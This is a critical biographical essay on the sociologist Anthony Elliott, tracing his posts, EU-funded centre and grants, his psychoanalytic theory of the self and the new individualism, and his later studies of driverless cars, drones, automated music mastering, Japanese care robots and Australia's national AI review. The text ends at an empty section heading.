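# Anthony Elliott: from Cambridge social theory to the sociology of AI

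## Who is Anthony Elliott, and what posts has he held?

Anthony Elliott is an Australian sociologist at Adelaide University, where he is Bradley Distinguished Professor of Sociology and directs the EU-funded Jean Monnet Centre of Excellence for Digital Transformations. He earned his doctorate at Cambridge under the sociologist Anthony Giddens, and for about twenty-five years he wrote mostly about psychoanalysis, identity and the effects of globalisation on personal life. Since the late 2010s his main subject has been artificial intelligence. His books on it, from *The Culture of AI* (2019) to *Algorithms of Anxiety* (2024), focus more on the people who live with predictive software than on the software itself.

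Elliott is not an engineer, but people consult him about AI partly because he sat on the expert group for a national review of AI by the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), the joint body of the country's academies. They also consult him because many of the disputed questions about AI are about people, such as whether someone who lets an app pick their partners has given up some control over their life. Sociologists were debating similar questions long before there were chatbots.

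Most of the public record of Elliott's career comes from profiles that he or his employers wrote. These are decent evidence for his posts and dates, though they sometimes disagree, but poor evidence for his standing, since a university has every reason to praise its own professor. Adelaide University's *Anthony Elliott*, his current official profile, calls him "one of the world's pre-eminent social theorists".

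### Social theory, Giddens and the reflexive self

Social theory is the part of sociology that builds general accounts of how societies work and how people act within them. Where another sociologist might count the divorces in a city over ten years, a social theorist would ask what marriage has become and what sort of society makes it end so often. Such accounts draw on other people's findings as much as on new data, which makes them hard to refute.

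Giddens is among the best-known British practitioners. He was Professor of Sociology at Cambridge, then director of the London School of Economics from 1997 to 2003, and he entered the House of Lords in 2004, according to LSE's *Professor Lord Tony Giddens*. Times Higher Education's *From lucid to learned to lame* divides his work into four phases. He began with commentary on Marx, Weber and Durkheim, then developed his own abstract theory, structuration, which holds that social structures shape what people do and exist only because people keep acting them out. From the mid-1980s he turned to how modern life had changed. *Modernity and Self-Identity* (1991), from this third phase, contains the idea that matters most for Elliott.

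That idea is the reflexive self, the view that modern people must continually choose and revise who they are in the light of new information. In this account, family, church and village settle most of a person's identity in a traditional society. When those authorities weaken, people must choose their own work, partners and beliefs, and be able to explain the choices to themselves. They draw on information from doctors, statisticians, therapists and self-help books, but it keeps changing, so no choice is final. A couple who marry today know that many marriages fail, so they may marry later, sign a property agreement or see a counsellor at the first sign of trouble. These decisions change marriage for later couples. The self is called "reflexive" because knowledge about social life feeds back into social life and changes it.

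The self in this picture is rather well informed and calm. Elliott's early books drew on Freud and were largely about what this picture leaves out.

### From Melbourne to Adelaide

Elliott took an honours degree at the University of Melbourne. His profile at the University of South Australia (UniSA), his employer until 2026, lists the subject as political science, while his Adelaide University profile now lists politics and sociology. A Packer Scholarship from the Cambridge Commonwealth Trust then paid for a PhD in social theory at Cambridge. His university profiles and *Professor Anthony Elliott* (2018), the biography ACOLA published during the AI review, name Giddens as his supervisor.

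His official profiles give neither the title nor the year of the thesis, but two other dates help to place it. He has been a Senior Member of King's College, Cambridge, since 1991, and Blackwell published his first book, *Social Theory and Psychoanalysis in Transition*, in 1992. The book may be a revision of the thesis, as first academic books often are, but this is a guess.

The record of Elliott's career is thinnest for the 1990s, because his official profiles go straight from his doctorate to a chair in 2004. In November 1998 the *Times Higher Education* printed his short defence of psychoanalysis, *The force of Freud*, and a note at the end describes him as a research fellow in political science at the University of Melbourne. So he had returned to Australia, and to his old university, by then. His profiles don't give start or end dates for the fellowship.

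By 2002 Elliott was back in England. The author's note to the second edition of his *Psychoanalytic Theory* (2002) lists him as Professor of Social and Political Theory at the University of the West of England and director of its Centre for Critical Theory. The publisher's biography for his *Social Theory Since Freud* (2004) gives the same post. Oddly, his Australian profiles omit it.

The dates of Elliott's posts are firmer from 2004. He was Professor of Sociology at the University of Kent from 2004 to 2006, then moved to Flinders University in Adelaide, where he headed the sociology department and served as Associate Deputy Vice-Chancellor (Research) until 2012. AustLit, an independent database of Australian writing, also records the move from Kent to Flinders.

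In October 2012 he moved across Adelaide to direct the Hawke Research Institute, UniSA's centre for the social sciences and humanities. When he arrived, he complained that it held nearly all its events in the city. In an interview for *The Hawke's global vision* in The Adelaide Review, he promised to take lectures to Sydney, Melbourne and Brisbane, bring in speakers from Yale, and hold a national summit on asylum policy with the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia. He told Campus Review that he wanted "a more intensive research agenda that works in the global context". Most of his posts since have likewise combined academic management with social theory.

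He left the institute in 2016 and by 2018 was UniSA's Dean of External Engagement and Research Professor of Sociology. The Bradley professorship came later. It appears in his UniSA profile, whose text dates from after June 2023, but not in ACOLA's biography of December 2018. In 2026 UniSA merged with the University of Adelaide to form Adelaide University, and his post moved with it. Adelaide University's staff page *Anthony Elliott* still listed him as Dean on 29 January 2026, but the university's *Prof Anthony Elliott*, which he updated himself on 23 February, lists only his title of Executive Director of the Jean Monnet Centre.

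### The Hawke EU Centre and its grants

That centre began with a different director and subject. In July 2014 the University of South Australia (2014) announced that the Hawke Research Institute, then under Elliott, had won European Commission money for a Hawke EU Centre for Mobilities, Migrations and Cultural Transformations. The funding agreement was worth $1.5 million. Jennifer Rutherford, a sociologist and literary theorist, directed the centre, which focused on the displacement of people and communities. In October, ahead of a launch by the former prime minister Bob Hawke, Rutherford told the university that the scale of displacement was unprecedented.

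The centre was meant to build goodwill and familiarity with the EU as well as produce research. According to an Australian Government notice, it was one of five in Australia that the EU funded jointly with the host universities, and the EU's ambassador at the time, Sem Fabrizi, described them as a public outreach programme. The notice refers to funding up to 2016, whereas Elliott's UniSA profile lists the grant as running to February 2018. An extension would explain the difference, but neither source confirms one.

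Elliott led the next grant himself. In 2018 he won more than $600,000 for two linked projects, according to the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia's *Professor Anthony Elliott wins prestigious European Union grants*. One was the Hawke EU Jean Monnet Centre of Excellence, due to open that September. The EU's Erasmus+ programme names its awards for European studies after Jean Monnet, one of the founders of European integration, and a Centre of Excellence is a university centre in that field. The other was a Jean Monnet Network of twelve researchers in Australia, Germany, Denmark, Estonia, New Zealand and Japan, set up to study how driverless vehicles affect society.

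Driverless vehicles connect the centre's old subject, mobilities research, with its new one, AI. Mobilities research is the study of how the movement of people, goods and information shapes social life, so cars are an obvious topic for it, and a driverless car is also a machine that makes decisions. Elliott could therefore move towards AI without leaving the field that had brought the centre its funding.

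The University of South Australia's brochure presented the new centre as a focal point for relations between the EU and Australia, when the two were about to negotiate a free trade agreement. Erasmus+ renewed the grant for three years in 2022, and the university credited the centre's research, teaching and public events. After a four-month gap, a further grant began in November 2025 and runs to the end of October 2028. It funds a Jean Monnet Centre of Excellence on Digital Transformations, a name that no longer includes migration and mobilities.

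The centre still does some work on migration and Europe. In late 2023 the University of South Australia was publicising talks by a centre member, Louis Everuss, on the digitisation of borders. The centre's research must still bear on European integration or EU–Australia relations, according to Adelaide University's page *Jean Monnet Centre of Excellence for Digital Transformations*. The page's examples include work by Elliott's team on the social effects of generative AI and a project by Susan Luckman on business skills in creative industries courses. The grants show that Elliott is good at winning and renewing European funding, but they do not mean that the EU endorses his views on AI.

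These awards often get confused with a Jean Monnet Chair, a teaching and research post that the European Commission awards to an individual professor of EU studies, according to HM Business School's *Jean Monnet Chair*. Elliott's official profiles list his honours freely, including the Centre and the Network, but mention no Chair. The confusion may arise because Adelaide has had holders of the Chair. Richard Pomfret received one in the economics of European integration in 2017, according to the University of Adelaide, and the university's *Jean Monnet Chair in Trade & Environment* lists Peter Draper as the holder of another. Both were at the University of Adelaide, which has since merged with Elliott's university.

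### Visiting posts and honours

Elliott has held visiting posts almost continuously since 2010. UniSA's year-by-year list includes University College Dublin from 2010 to 2018, the Open University in Britain from 2010 to 2015, and Trinity College Dublin in 2013 and 2014. He is still a visiting professor at University College Dublin. Some of these posts are tied to his collaborations. He was a visiting fellow at Lancaster University's Mobilities Laboratory in 2010, the year he published *Mobile Lives* with John Urry, who worked there. His connection with Keio University in Japan is listed from 2014, a year after he co-edited a companion to Japanese social theory, and he is now a Super-Global Visiting Professor there. The list includes the University of Paris II for 2015, and UniSA announced a visiting professorship there in August 2020.

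Elliott held two fellowships in France in autumn 2026. Paris IAS's *Anthony Elliott* lists a writing residency at the Paris Institute for Advanced Study from 1 to 30 September, on handing decisions over to machines. In October and November he was a Distinguished Fellow at the Maison de la Création et de l'Innovation (MaCI) in Grenoble, with a project on loneliness and predictive AI, according to MaCI's *Anthony Elliott*. Adelaide University also lists a visiting fellowship at St Cross College, Oxford, for the same year.

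The Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia elected Elliott a fellow in 2009. Its British counterpart did the same in October 2020, when he was one of 73 new fellows (University of South Australia, 2020). In the King's Birthday Honours of June 2023, he became a Member of the Order of Australia for his work in education, research and social science policy. The University of Melbourne gave him a lifetime achievement award in 2024.

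Elliott's most unusual honour for a sociologist is his election to the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences, which has about 1,300 fellows, some 300 of them from outside Sweden. Grenoble's profile dates the election to 2026, but the academy's own register, *Anthony Elliott*, has 2025 and is probably right. The later date probably comes from Adelaide University's announcement, *Renowned sociologist awarded prestigious Fellowship* (2026), which appeared on 6 January. In it Elliott said that "as a social scientist it is especially pleasing" to have the recognition.

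### What "over 50 books" counts

Nearly every recent profile credits him with about fifty books. The figure has grown quickly. Campus Review and The Adelaide Review gave it as "more than 25" when he took over the Hawke institute, The Conversation's *Anthony Elliott* gives "some 40", and by 2026 Adelaide University gave "more than 50". Most profiles call him "author and editor" of these books, but UniSA's describes a social theorist "with over 50 books", which could suggest that all of them are monographs.

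An earlier version of Adelaide University's *Anthony Elliott* has 39 entries under books from 2004 onwards, which allows a rough check of the profiles' count. Several are duplicate handbook entries, and others are second or third editions. Without these repeats, 28 titles remain. Elliott wrote twelve alone and four with a co-author; eleven are edited volumes or anthologies, and one is a reissue of early works. Books from before 2004, such as *The Mourning of John Lennon* and the edited collection *Freud 2000*, would add to the total, but it is hard to see how it reaches fifty without later editions. The profiles include no explanation of that figure.

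Four of the twelve solo titles on the list are later editions or reissues of books he had published by 2002. The other eight are new, which is still a lot for twenty years. Citations are a better guide to which books other scholars use. The same list gives Scopus citation counts of 881 for *Mobile Lives* and 129 for *The Culture of AI*, which was published nine years later. The current version of the profile is unreliable for counting his articles because its list now includes many papers on heart rhythm disorders by a namesake.

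## What did he argue about the self before he wrote about AI?

Elliott's main idea was that sociologists cannot explain how people live without explaining what they imagine, desire and repress. He first used it to criticize other theorists and later to explain cosmetic surgery, insecure work and mobile phones.

### Why sociology needed the unconscious

People often go along with arrangements that make them unhappy. A woman may already know that her job is ruining her health and still feel ashamed at the thought of leaving it, so more information won't help her. Freud explained this by arguing that much of mental life is unconscious. People repress, or keep out of awareness, wishes and memories they cannot bear, and these come back as dreams, symptoms and attachments that they can't explain.

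In *Social Theory and Psychoanalysis in Transition* (1992; second edition 1999), Elliott asked what social theorists had made of this. He began with the Frankfurt School, German critical theorists such as Theodor Adorno and Herbert Marcuse, who used Freud to argue that capitalism shapes people's desires as well as their working hours. Elliott thought they portrayed people as too passive. If society completely determines what people desire, it is hard to see how anyone could come to want a different society.

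Elliott made a related criticism of the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. In Lacan's account, an infant first gets a sense of being one whole person from its reflection in a mirror, or from the way other people respond to it. That image is more complete than anything the infant feels, so the self starts out as a mistake. Language, which no child chooses, then fixes the child's place among other people. Drawing on the philosopher and psychoanalyst Cornelius Castoriadis, Elliott objected that an infant must already be able to imagine before it can take a reflection to be itself. On this view, imagination creates as well as deceives.

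Castoriadis applied this to whole societies. His term "social imaginary" means the shared, created meanings through which a society understands itself. For example, people who share the idea of a career expect working life to have stages and a peak, plan their lives accordingly, and feel like failures when they stall, though nothing in nature requires a working life to take that form. Because people created such meanings, they can change them, so Castoriadis's theory allowed for the social change that Elliott found lacking in the Frankfurt School and Lacan.

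Castoriadis pictures the infant's mind as a sealed world and, as is well known, struggles to explain how other people get in. The psychoanalyst Julia Kristeva is more helpful here. She described a layer of meaning made of rhythm, tone and bodily feeling, which a child shares with its mother before it can speak and which adults keep beneath their words. In this view, other people are part of the self from the beginning. Kristeva also wrote about melancholia, in which a person cannot mourn a loss because they cannot put it into words. Elliott returned to melancholia in a 2014 chapter, "On the melancholia of new individualism", which Adelaide University lists among his works.

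By the time of *Critical Visions*, Elliott (2003) was placing imagination and creativity at the centre of social theory. He argued for this mostly by interpreting other theorists, and his argument has the usual problem of psychoanalytic explanations. If a man denies having a repressed wish, an analyst can treat the denial as a sign of repression, so it's not clear what the man could say that would count against the analyst's explanation.

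### What Giddens and Beck left out

Elliott never rejected his supervisor Giddens's idea of the reflexive self. In *A teoria do novo individualismo* (2018), written in Portuguese for a Brazilian journal, he says that it captures central features of contemporary life. But he objects that Giddens puts thinking above feeling, and uses Giddens's treatment of divorce as an example. Giddens accepts that divorce brings pain and mourning, but stresses that many people go over what went wrong, consider what they might do next, and come out with a new sense of who they are.

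A man could do all of this conscientiously and then marry the same sort of person again. He cannot monitor a pattern he doesn't know about, and reading another book on relationships may even be his way of avoiding it. Elliott agrees that people monitor and choose, but argues that they also imagine, desire and repress, and that this affects what they notice about themselves. Giddens's *Modernity and Self-Identity* does discuss anxiety at length and draws on psychoanalysts such as Erik Erikson and Donald Winnicott, so the disagreement is more about emphasis than Elliott sometimes suggests.

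Michel Foucault and followers such as Nikolas Rose argued that medicine, schooling and counselling train people to watch over their own conduct. Elliott thinks they make the opposite mistake from Giddens, because they treat the self as a mere effect of the techniques that shape it and overlook how people struggle with their circumstances. He surveyed such rival accounts in his textbook *Concepts of the Self*, which reached its third edition in 2014.

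He made a similar criticism of the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who argued that modern societies produce their own worst dangers, such as nuclear accidents and pollution, and leave individuals to cope with them. In "Beck's Sociology of Risk" (2002), Elliott objected that Beck treated risk too objectively and instrumentally, as if the dangers were simply there and people made calculations about them. He also thought Beck had not explained how the side effects of modern industry lead people to reflect on them.

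Suppose two mothers read the same warning about infected beef. One stops buying beef and forgets about it. The other lies awake for weeks, and her fear is partly about something else, perhaps a child she nearly lost. Both face the same risk and have the same information, so neither factor explains the difference. The article has 232 Scopus citations on the university's list, more than any of his other articles there.

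### The new individualism

*The New Individualism* (2006), which Elliott wrote with the American sociologist Charles Lemert, moved from criticising theorists to describing a whole culture. Its thesis is that globalisation presses people to reinvent themselves constantly and quickly, at an emotional cost. Elliott (2010), in *The New Individualist Perspective*, gives it four components:

- a relentless emphasis on reinventing oneself, from home and career to face and body;
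- a hunger for instant change, which he sees in makeover television, speed dating and compulsive shopping;
- a fascination with speed, so that people always feel in danger of moving too slowly;
- a preoccupation with the short term, so that life becomes a string of episodes.

Individualism is an old idea. Alexis de Tocqueville, writing about America in the 1830s, called it a "mature and calm feeling", and Elliott pictures a gentleman retiring to his library. Elliott says the new individualism thrives on "feelings of panic".

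The panic starts at work. Companies moved manufacturing to low-wage countries, then began moving office jobs too. Elliott cites an estimate by the economist Gene Grossman that 30 to 40 million American service jobs could go abroad, and the sociologist Richard Sennett's figure that a new American graduate can expect about twelve jobs in a lifetime. When nobody stays long, employers care less about what people have achieved and more about how readily they will change. People then start to judge themselves the same way. Out of what Elliott calls the fear of disposability, they try to become faster, leaner and more inventive before someone decides to do without them.

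He admits in the 2010 article that offshoring had so far affected only a small proportion of jobs in rich countries. People can fear something that rarely happens, but he then needs separate evidence of that fear, and his corporate examples don't provide it. He describes how Nokia went from paper to rubber boots to telephones, and how Cisco formed working groups so quickly that it couldn't count them. These examples show that companies reorganise, which few people doubted. In 2018 he was still presenting Nokia as a leader in mobile devices, four years after it had sold its handset business to Microsoft.

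Elliott returns to Freud to explain the emotional cost. In *Psychoanalytic social theory* (2014), he says that people grow by learning to bear guilt and tolerate periods of depression, and that this takes time, which is scarce in a fast society. So besides being tired, new individualists who replace a job, a partner or a city as soon as it disappoints them never mourn it. Elliott devoted the short book *Reinvention* (2013) to the demand for constant remaking.

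### Cosmetic surgery as the test case

Elliott devoted *Making the Cut* (2008) to cosmetic surgery, which remained his favourite example. In his 2018 article he values the American industry at more than $20 billion. This was less than Americans spent on cosmetics or diets, but he says surgery was growing faster. He also says the industry sold everything from Botox to liposuction with a promise of instant change.

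He explains cosmetic surgery by linking it to the labour market. When people expected to stay with one employer, they worried about specific things, such as whether the plant would close or whether they would get promoted. Once firms stop offering a settled future, the anxiety no longer has a definite object, so people turn it on themselves, and the body is one thing they can still change.

A 55-year-old salesman, for example, might have his eyelids lifted because his firm has just cut half his department and he thinks he looks tired in meetings. Giddens could describe much of this well, since the man has read about the risks, compared surgeons and made a choice about who he wants to be. Elliott would add that the man also has a fear he doesn't admit to and a fantasy that a fresher face will make him safe. The operation can't make him safe, and when the relief wears off, he begins to think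 about his jawline. Elliott calls this a culture of "next-ness", in which every improvement lasts only until the next one.

This is plausible, but the spending figures would look the same if surgery had become cheaper or safer, or if people were copying celebrities, the subject of a 2011 article by Elliott. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could compare people in secure and insecure jobs, or ask patients why they came. Elliott does neither in the 2018 article, though he does say that the economy doesn't wholly determine what people do and that earlier generations were anxious too.

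### Objections, a financial crash and Japan

Reviewers of *The New Individualism* liked its questions more than its answers. In *The very high price of me, me, me*, the Times Higher Education reviewer found the book's life stories vivid but wrote that they "owe very little in the end to psychoanalytical insight". This objection is especially serious for Elliott because, if the stories work just as well without Freud, a reader could accept the book's sociology of insecure work without its account of the unconscious.

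The sociologist Mark Carrigan was harsher. In *Realism, Reflexivity, Conflation, and Individualism* (2010), a review essay, he wrote that "methodological and empirical inadequacies" plagued much of the book. Carrigan (2013), introducing the essay on his website, added that the book's core point was not fundamentally original, because Beck, Giddens and Zygmunt Bauman had already said that modern people must manage their own lives. He wanted an account of what happens between global forces and a person's inner life, and he found one in the work of Margaret Archer, who studied the inner conversations in which people weigh their circumstances against what they care about. These conversations may lead two people under the same pressure to respond quite differently. Carrigan wants a better theory of how people deliberate, whereas Elliott thinks that sociologists already overrate deliberation.

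Elliott and Lemert added a long introduction to the 2009 revised edition of *The New Individualism*, replying to the standard criticisms. Carrigan, who reviewed this edition, thought the thesis was essentially unchanged. In his articles, Elliott defends the theory's originality by arguing that Giddens and Beck lack his emphasis on instant change and the fears it is supposed to relieve. This difference is real but modest.

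The financial crash of 2008 prompted another objection. If the new individualism belonged to an economy of easy credit and heavy shopping, it should have faded when that economy collapsed. Elliott argued in 2010 that it had grown stronger. He named two critical publications as part of the reaction to the crisis, although one, a review by Dennis Smith, came out in 2007. His main evidence was a newspaper story about Tom Ollquist, a former Lehman Brothers employee who had ended up making cold calls for a small bond firm. The journalists contrasted him with a colleague who had made a fortune by betting against Lehman's shares. Elliott took the story to show that Ollquist had moved too slowly.

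He compares the talk of "recovery" after the crash to repression, because it let people rebuild without asking what had gone wrong. The comparison is interesting, but his two examples, a newspaper story and a bestselling management guide, are thin evidence for a claim about global culture. And if both a boom and a crash confirm the theory, Elliott needs to say what would count against it.

Japan was a better test because the theory came from the rich cities of the West. Elliott, Masataka Katagiri and Atsushi Sawai (2010) first compared it with Japanese debates about privatisation and the line between public and private life. In *The New Individualism and Contemporary Japan* (2012), they divided post-war Japanese ideas of the self into four ages: the ideal, the dream, fiction and fragmentation. They described a shift, under pressure from globalisation and free-market policy, from identities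 based on a shared model of citizenship to ones that people have to construct for themselves.

They also examined changes in employment and the emotional effects of a rise in suicides. They concluded that the theory helps explain Japan, but found significant tensions between individual initiative and institutional pressure. These tensions matter for the theory as a whole, because a worker whose company orders him to be flexible is hardly expressing a hunger for change.

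### Feelings in a phone

*Mobile Lives*, which Elliott wrote with John Urry, is about people who live on the move. Elliott and Urry argue that people store their feelings in the small portable devices they use to organise such lives, and retrieve them later. Among the terms they coined are "miniaturized mobilities" for the devices and "affect storage" for this use of them ("affect" is the psychologists' word for feeling). In *Miniaturized mobilities* (2013), Elliott developed the argument for a psychoanalytic journal and added the term "containment". Psychoanalysts in the tradition of Melanie Klein use that term for the way a mother takes in a baby's distress and gives it back in a form the baby can bear.

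A traveller's use of her phone illustrates how this is meant to work. An engineer in Adelaide flies to Singapore every second Monday and feels guilty about leaving her son. She films him waving at the airport and keeps his voice messages. In Elliott's terms, she has put some of her guilt and longing into the phone, which holds them while she gets through her meetings. That night in the hotel, she plays the messages and has those feelings again, at a time she chooses and in an amount she can manage. Giddens would notice that she has arranged her calls sensibly around two time zones, but he would have less to say about why she sleeps with the phone under her pillow or panics when the battery runs out.

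The phone can also make her more anxious, because she may start to play the messages every hour and feel more worried after each one. Quigg (2012), reviewing *Mobile Lives*, found the discussion of how normal anxiety can turn into neurotic anxiety one of the more interesting parts of the book.

The "storage" metaphor can mislead, however, because the phone holds only a recording, and the feeling arises afresh in the person who plays it. If her son has been rude to her that morning, the same message may only annoy her. Soldiers also carried letters and photographs for much the same purpose long before phones. The phone differs in that it is always at hand and the boy can answer. This may well change how people cope with being apart, but Elliott and Urry's term is only a label for this change and doesn't show how large it is.

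They drew partly on interviews, including the story of Robert and Gemma, a couple with children who spend much of their lives apart. Quigg, who studies how places affect health, enjoyed the book but found it hard to use in her own work because it is mostly about affluent people in rich countries. The people she studies also move a lot, but often because they are migrants or want to escape bad circumstances. Elliott's other research had a similar focus. The Australian Research Council gave him and Lemert $250,000 to study Australian expatriates, and gave him and Urry $150,000 to study work travel and global airports. In the 2010 article he does say that the new individualism is found "especially (but not only)" in expensive Western cities. A domestic worker in Singapore who keeps her children's voices on her phone would probably be a better test of the idea than another executive.

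## How did he come to study AI?

In a 2024 *Recently Published Book Spotlight* on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Elliott said his research has three connected strands. He began with what people must be like to be able to act and choose. He then added modernity and globalisation, the subject of *On Society* (2012), written with Bryan Turner, and of *Mobile Lives*. Finally, he added the digital revolution, which he regards as a new phase of modern society organised around prediction, calculation and data. His AI books are about this phase, which he calls "algorithmic modernity".

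On this account, Elliott's earlier work was leading to AI. He dates the start of the project to "some twenty years ago", or about 2004, although his first book on the human agent came out in 1992. A more important gap is that he says little about grants and co-authors, which explain a good deal about when he turned to AI and which parts of it he studied. Until 2015, the journal articles on Adelaide University's list cover subjects such as psychoanalysis, cosmetic surgery, Japan and airports. Robots and AI first appear in the titles of his grants in 2016 and in the titles of his articles in 2018. Titles are a crude test, since his 2016 chapter on "posthuman identity" may well discuss robots, but they show when robots and AI became his main subject.

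### From airports to robots

Elliott's move into studying AI began with two Australian grants. In 2016 the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia gave him $18,270 for "Robotics, Artificial Intelligence, and the Future of Work", a project with Thomas Birtchnell, a geographer at the University of Wollongong, and the sociologist Bob Holton. The Australian Research Council gave him $429,401 for "Enhanced Humans, Robotics and the Future of Work". He worked on that project with Birtchnell, John Urry and the geographer David Bissell.

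These were mostly people he knew from mobilities research. Birtchnell had co-edited *Elite Mobilities* (2014), which includes a chapter by Elliott on the travelling rich. Elliott had also just published two articles on airports, one of them with Urry. Airports already had check-in kiosks and automatic passport gates, so someone studying how people move through them would have met automation early. He still uses airports as an example. In the 2024 interview he cites doors that open by themselves as a case of AI working unseen, though a motion sensor can open a door without AI.

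Urry died in March 2016, and the University of South Australia dates the larger project from 9 June, so he could have helped plan it but not carry it out. The project's end date is uncertain because one list on Elliott's profile gives 2020 and another gives April 2022.

A second Research Council project, "Industry 4.0 ecosystems", ran from May 2018 to April 2022 and compared changes in working life. "Industry 4.0" is a German term for factories in which machines, sensors and software exchange data and adjust production with little human help. None of the publications on Elliott's profile has the term in its title, so it is hard to tell what came of the project. The university lists Volvo and IBM Research among his outside partners but doesn't link either to a particular grant. In 2019 the journal *Applied Mobilities* published a conversation about automated transport between Elliott, Anders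 Eugensson of Volvo and the mobilities researcher Sven Kesselring.

### Driverless vehicles and armed drones

The most cited article from these years, with 135 Scopus citations, is *Autonomous automobilities*, on driverless vehicles (Bissell, Birtchnell and colleagues, 2018). It appeared online in *Current Sociology* in 2018 and in print in 2020. Bissell, Birtchnell and colleagues criticised popular writers for tending to assume that the technology would determine its own effects, and social scientists for mostly limiting themselves to regulation, safety and efficiency. They proposed studying instead how the vehicles might change people's experiences, inequalities, labour and whole transport systems.

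A safety engineer studying a robotaxi service would count its crashes. A mobilities researcher would also ask what passengers do with the time they no longer spend driving, which suburbs the company leaves out, who cleans the cars at night, and whether the city cuts its buses once enough people have stopped taking them. Bus cuts could make life worse for people who can't afford the taxis, even if the taxis are perfectly safe.

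But Bissell and colleagues describe their method as speculative, and they did no fieldwork for the article. It lists questions and gives reasons for asking them, which is respectable work but not evidence that any of these effects will happen. This probably helps explain the citations, since later researchers can cite a research agenda whatever they find.

Elliott's writing on weapons also relies on argument. In 2019 he published "Automated mobilities: from weaponized drones to killer bots" in the *Journal of Sociology*. Drones bear on mobility because they change who has to travel. The aircraft flies over one country while its pilot sits in another and drives home after the shift. An autonomous weapon also removes the pilot's decision. In *The transformation of mobility*, Elliott and Boyd (2020) called their approach to complex automated systems of movement "mobilities 3.0" and used military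 AI as their test case.

In the 2024 interview, Elliott says that some forty countries have developed the capacity for killer robots, but his evidence is thin. He concedes that there are no precise figures and relies on an estimate by Sir Roger Carr, whom he calls a former chief executive of the arms maker BAE, though Carr was its chairman. The count also depends on the definition of a killer robot, since a gun that shoots down incoming missiles is very different from a drone that chooses which person to kill.

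### In the mastering studio

Elliott had fieldwork to draw on for the music industry. *Automating the black art* (Birtchnell and Elliott, 2018) is a study of audio mastering, the last stage in producing a recording. A mastering engineer takes the finished mix, removes clicks and distortion, balances the sound, usually makes it louder, and checks that it will work on a car stereo as well as on expensive speakers. Wollongong's repository lists a grant number from the Research Council's 2016 round for the paper, so it very probably came out of the "Enhanced Humans" project.

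Mastering was a clever choice because software could already do it, even though many people thought creative work was safe from automation. The job takes a trained ear and a sense of musical fashion, but a Montreal company had been selling an automatic mastering service, LANDR, since 2014. A musician uploads a track, and the software analyses it and applies the processing it calculates will suit that kind of music.

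In 2017 the researchers interviewed established mastering engineers, a few of whom had been in the business for more than thirty years. They also observed nineteen studios. They don't say how many people they interviewed.

The most prestigious engineers all agreed that AI was hurting the bottom end of the market. That end had grown in the 2000s, when cheap or pirated software let amateurs set up at home, many of them in rooms with bad acoustics. One engineer thought LANDR would probably do better than someone mastering in a square room with poor speakers, who can't hear that he has added too much bass. At the top end, clients still came by word of mouth, and some engineers invited musicians to sit in on the work, selling time with them as part of the service.

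Other engineers automated their own work. The American engineer Colin Leonard launched ARIA, which runs a track through his studio's equipment and returns it within minutes without anybody listening to it. Birtchnell and Elliott also describe uses of automated mastering that take little work from established engineers, such as musicians testing a mix before paying a person to master it, or making demos to win live bookings.

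The interviews are best on how people learn the trade. Older engineers started by making tea and fetching pizza at two in the morning, and learned the rest by sitting near someone good. One remembered the Friday gin and tonics at a record company as "brainstorming". An engineer in his thirties said that people now teach themselves and take longer to learn. Cheap software and home studios had begun this change before LANDR existed, so AI isn't the only cause. But if AI also does the simple jobs, beginners will have fewer chances to improve.

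I would trust these findings about the top of the trade more than those about the bottom.

The interviewees were recognised professionals who had survived, and the amateurs losing work to LANDR were their competitors. Successful people also have a reason to believe that a machine threatens only those below them. Birtchnell and Elliott claim more than their interviews support when they call the shared life of the studio "insurmountable to AI". Software can't learn as an apprentice does, but it may not need to, since LANDR drew on large databases of recordings that people had already mastered.

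It is also unclear how much of the study is Elliott's. Birtchnell is the first author, and at one point the text slips from "we" to "I", which may mean that one of them wrote much of it.

### Care robots in Japan

Elliott's work on care robots grew out of older friendships. In April 2017 UniSA (2017) announced a two-year Toyota Foundation grant for him to compare robots in aged care in Japan and Australia. The team included Atsushi Sawai and Masataka Katagiri, with whom he had tested whether the theory of the new individualism applied to Japan, and Eric Hsu, who had written with him about the speed of modern life. They promised to assess the robots' social consequences, with a focus on policy. But the university said the project would examine how robots "will deliver greater efficiencies in care", which assumes a benefit that the study should surely test.

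*The development of aged care robots in Japan as a varied process* (Hsu, Elliott and colleagues, 2020) almost certainly came from this grant, since four of the five authors were on the team. As the title indicates, they argue that these robots do not develop along a single path. This matters for policy because a government that treats "care robots" as one thing may fund a lifting machine and a talking toy seal for the same reasons. Tamaki-Welply, in *Re-Configuring Users of Technologies Applied to Long-Term Care Settings*, groups a 2020 study by Hsu and colleagues, presumably this one, with research on the views and assumptions behind technology development. That is a different subject from whether old people are better off with a robot. The title mentions only Japan, although the grant was for a comparison with Australia.

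### The national review of AI

By then Elliott was also advising on policy. The National Science and Technology Council and Australia's Chief Scientist, Alan Finkel, commissioned the Australian Council of Learned Academies to review AI. Elliott's profile calls the first council by its earlier name, the Commonwealth Science Council. He sat on the review's scoping committee in 2017 and then on its expert working group until 2019.

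The AI researcher Toby Walsh and the philosopher Neil Levy chaired the seven-member group, which also included the anthropologist Genevieve Bell and the burns surgeon Fiona Wood. Elliott was the only member listed as a fellow of the Academy of the Social Sciences, which had paid for his robotics project in 2016. That grant may well have helped him get the seat. One member, possibly Elliott, described the work in a launch-day article, the Melbourne PC User Group's *How Australia can make AI work for our economy*. After nine months on the group, the writer recalled how hard it had been to distinguish between "euphoric and cataclysmic visions of AI".

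The group drew on written submissions from experts in Australia, New Zealand and elsewhere. Its report, *The effective and ethical development of artificial intelligence* (Walsh, Levy and colleagues, 2019), is fairly optimistic. It recommends an independently led national body to bring government, industry and the public together, and it advises against writing a whole new set of laws. Walsh and colleagues thought that existing rules on human rights, privacy and data could govern much of AI, and that governments should change them only where necessary. They also wanted measures of wellbeing used alongside GDP, because a country can get richer from AI while many of its people feel worse off. At the launch, ACOLA's *Human Intelligence the key to the Artificial Intelligence age* (2019) also called for a national strategy and a community awareness campaign.

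Elliott told the APA's blog that his research had "directly influenced policy on AI", and gave this review as his example. The review shows that the government's advisers wanted his opinion, but not that ministers decided anything differently because of his research. His share of the report can't be identified either, because all seven members signed it as joint authors. Walsh and colleagues say that schools and universities should teach "emotional literacy" as machines take over other tasks. This may reflect Elliott's influence, since he began with Freud and in 2024 called for "emotional literacy" in how society deals with smart machines, but many other people use the phrase.

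### Still studying movement

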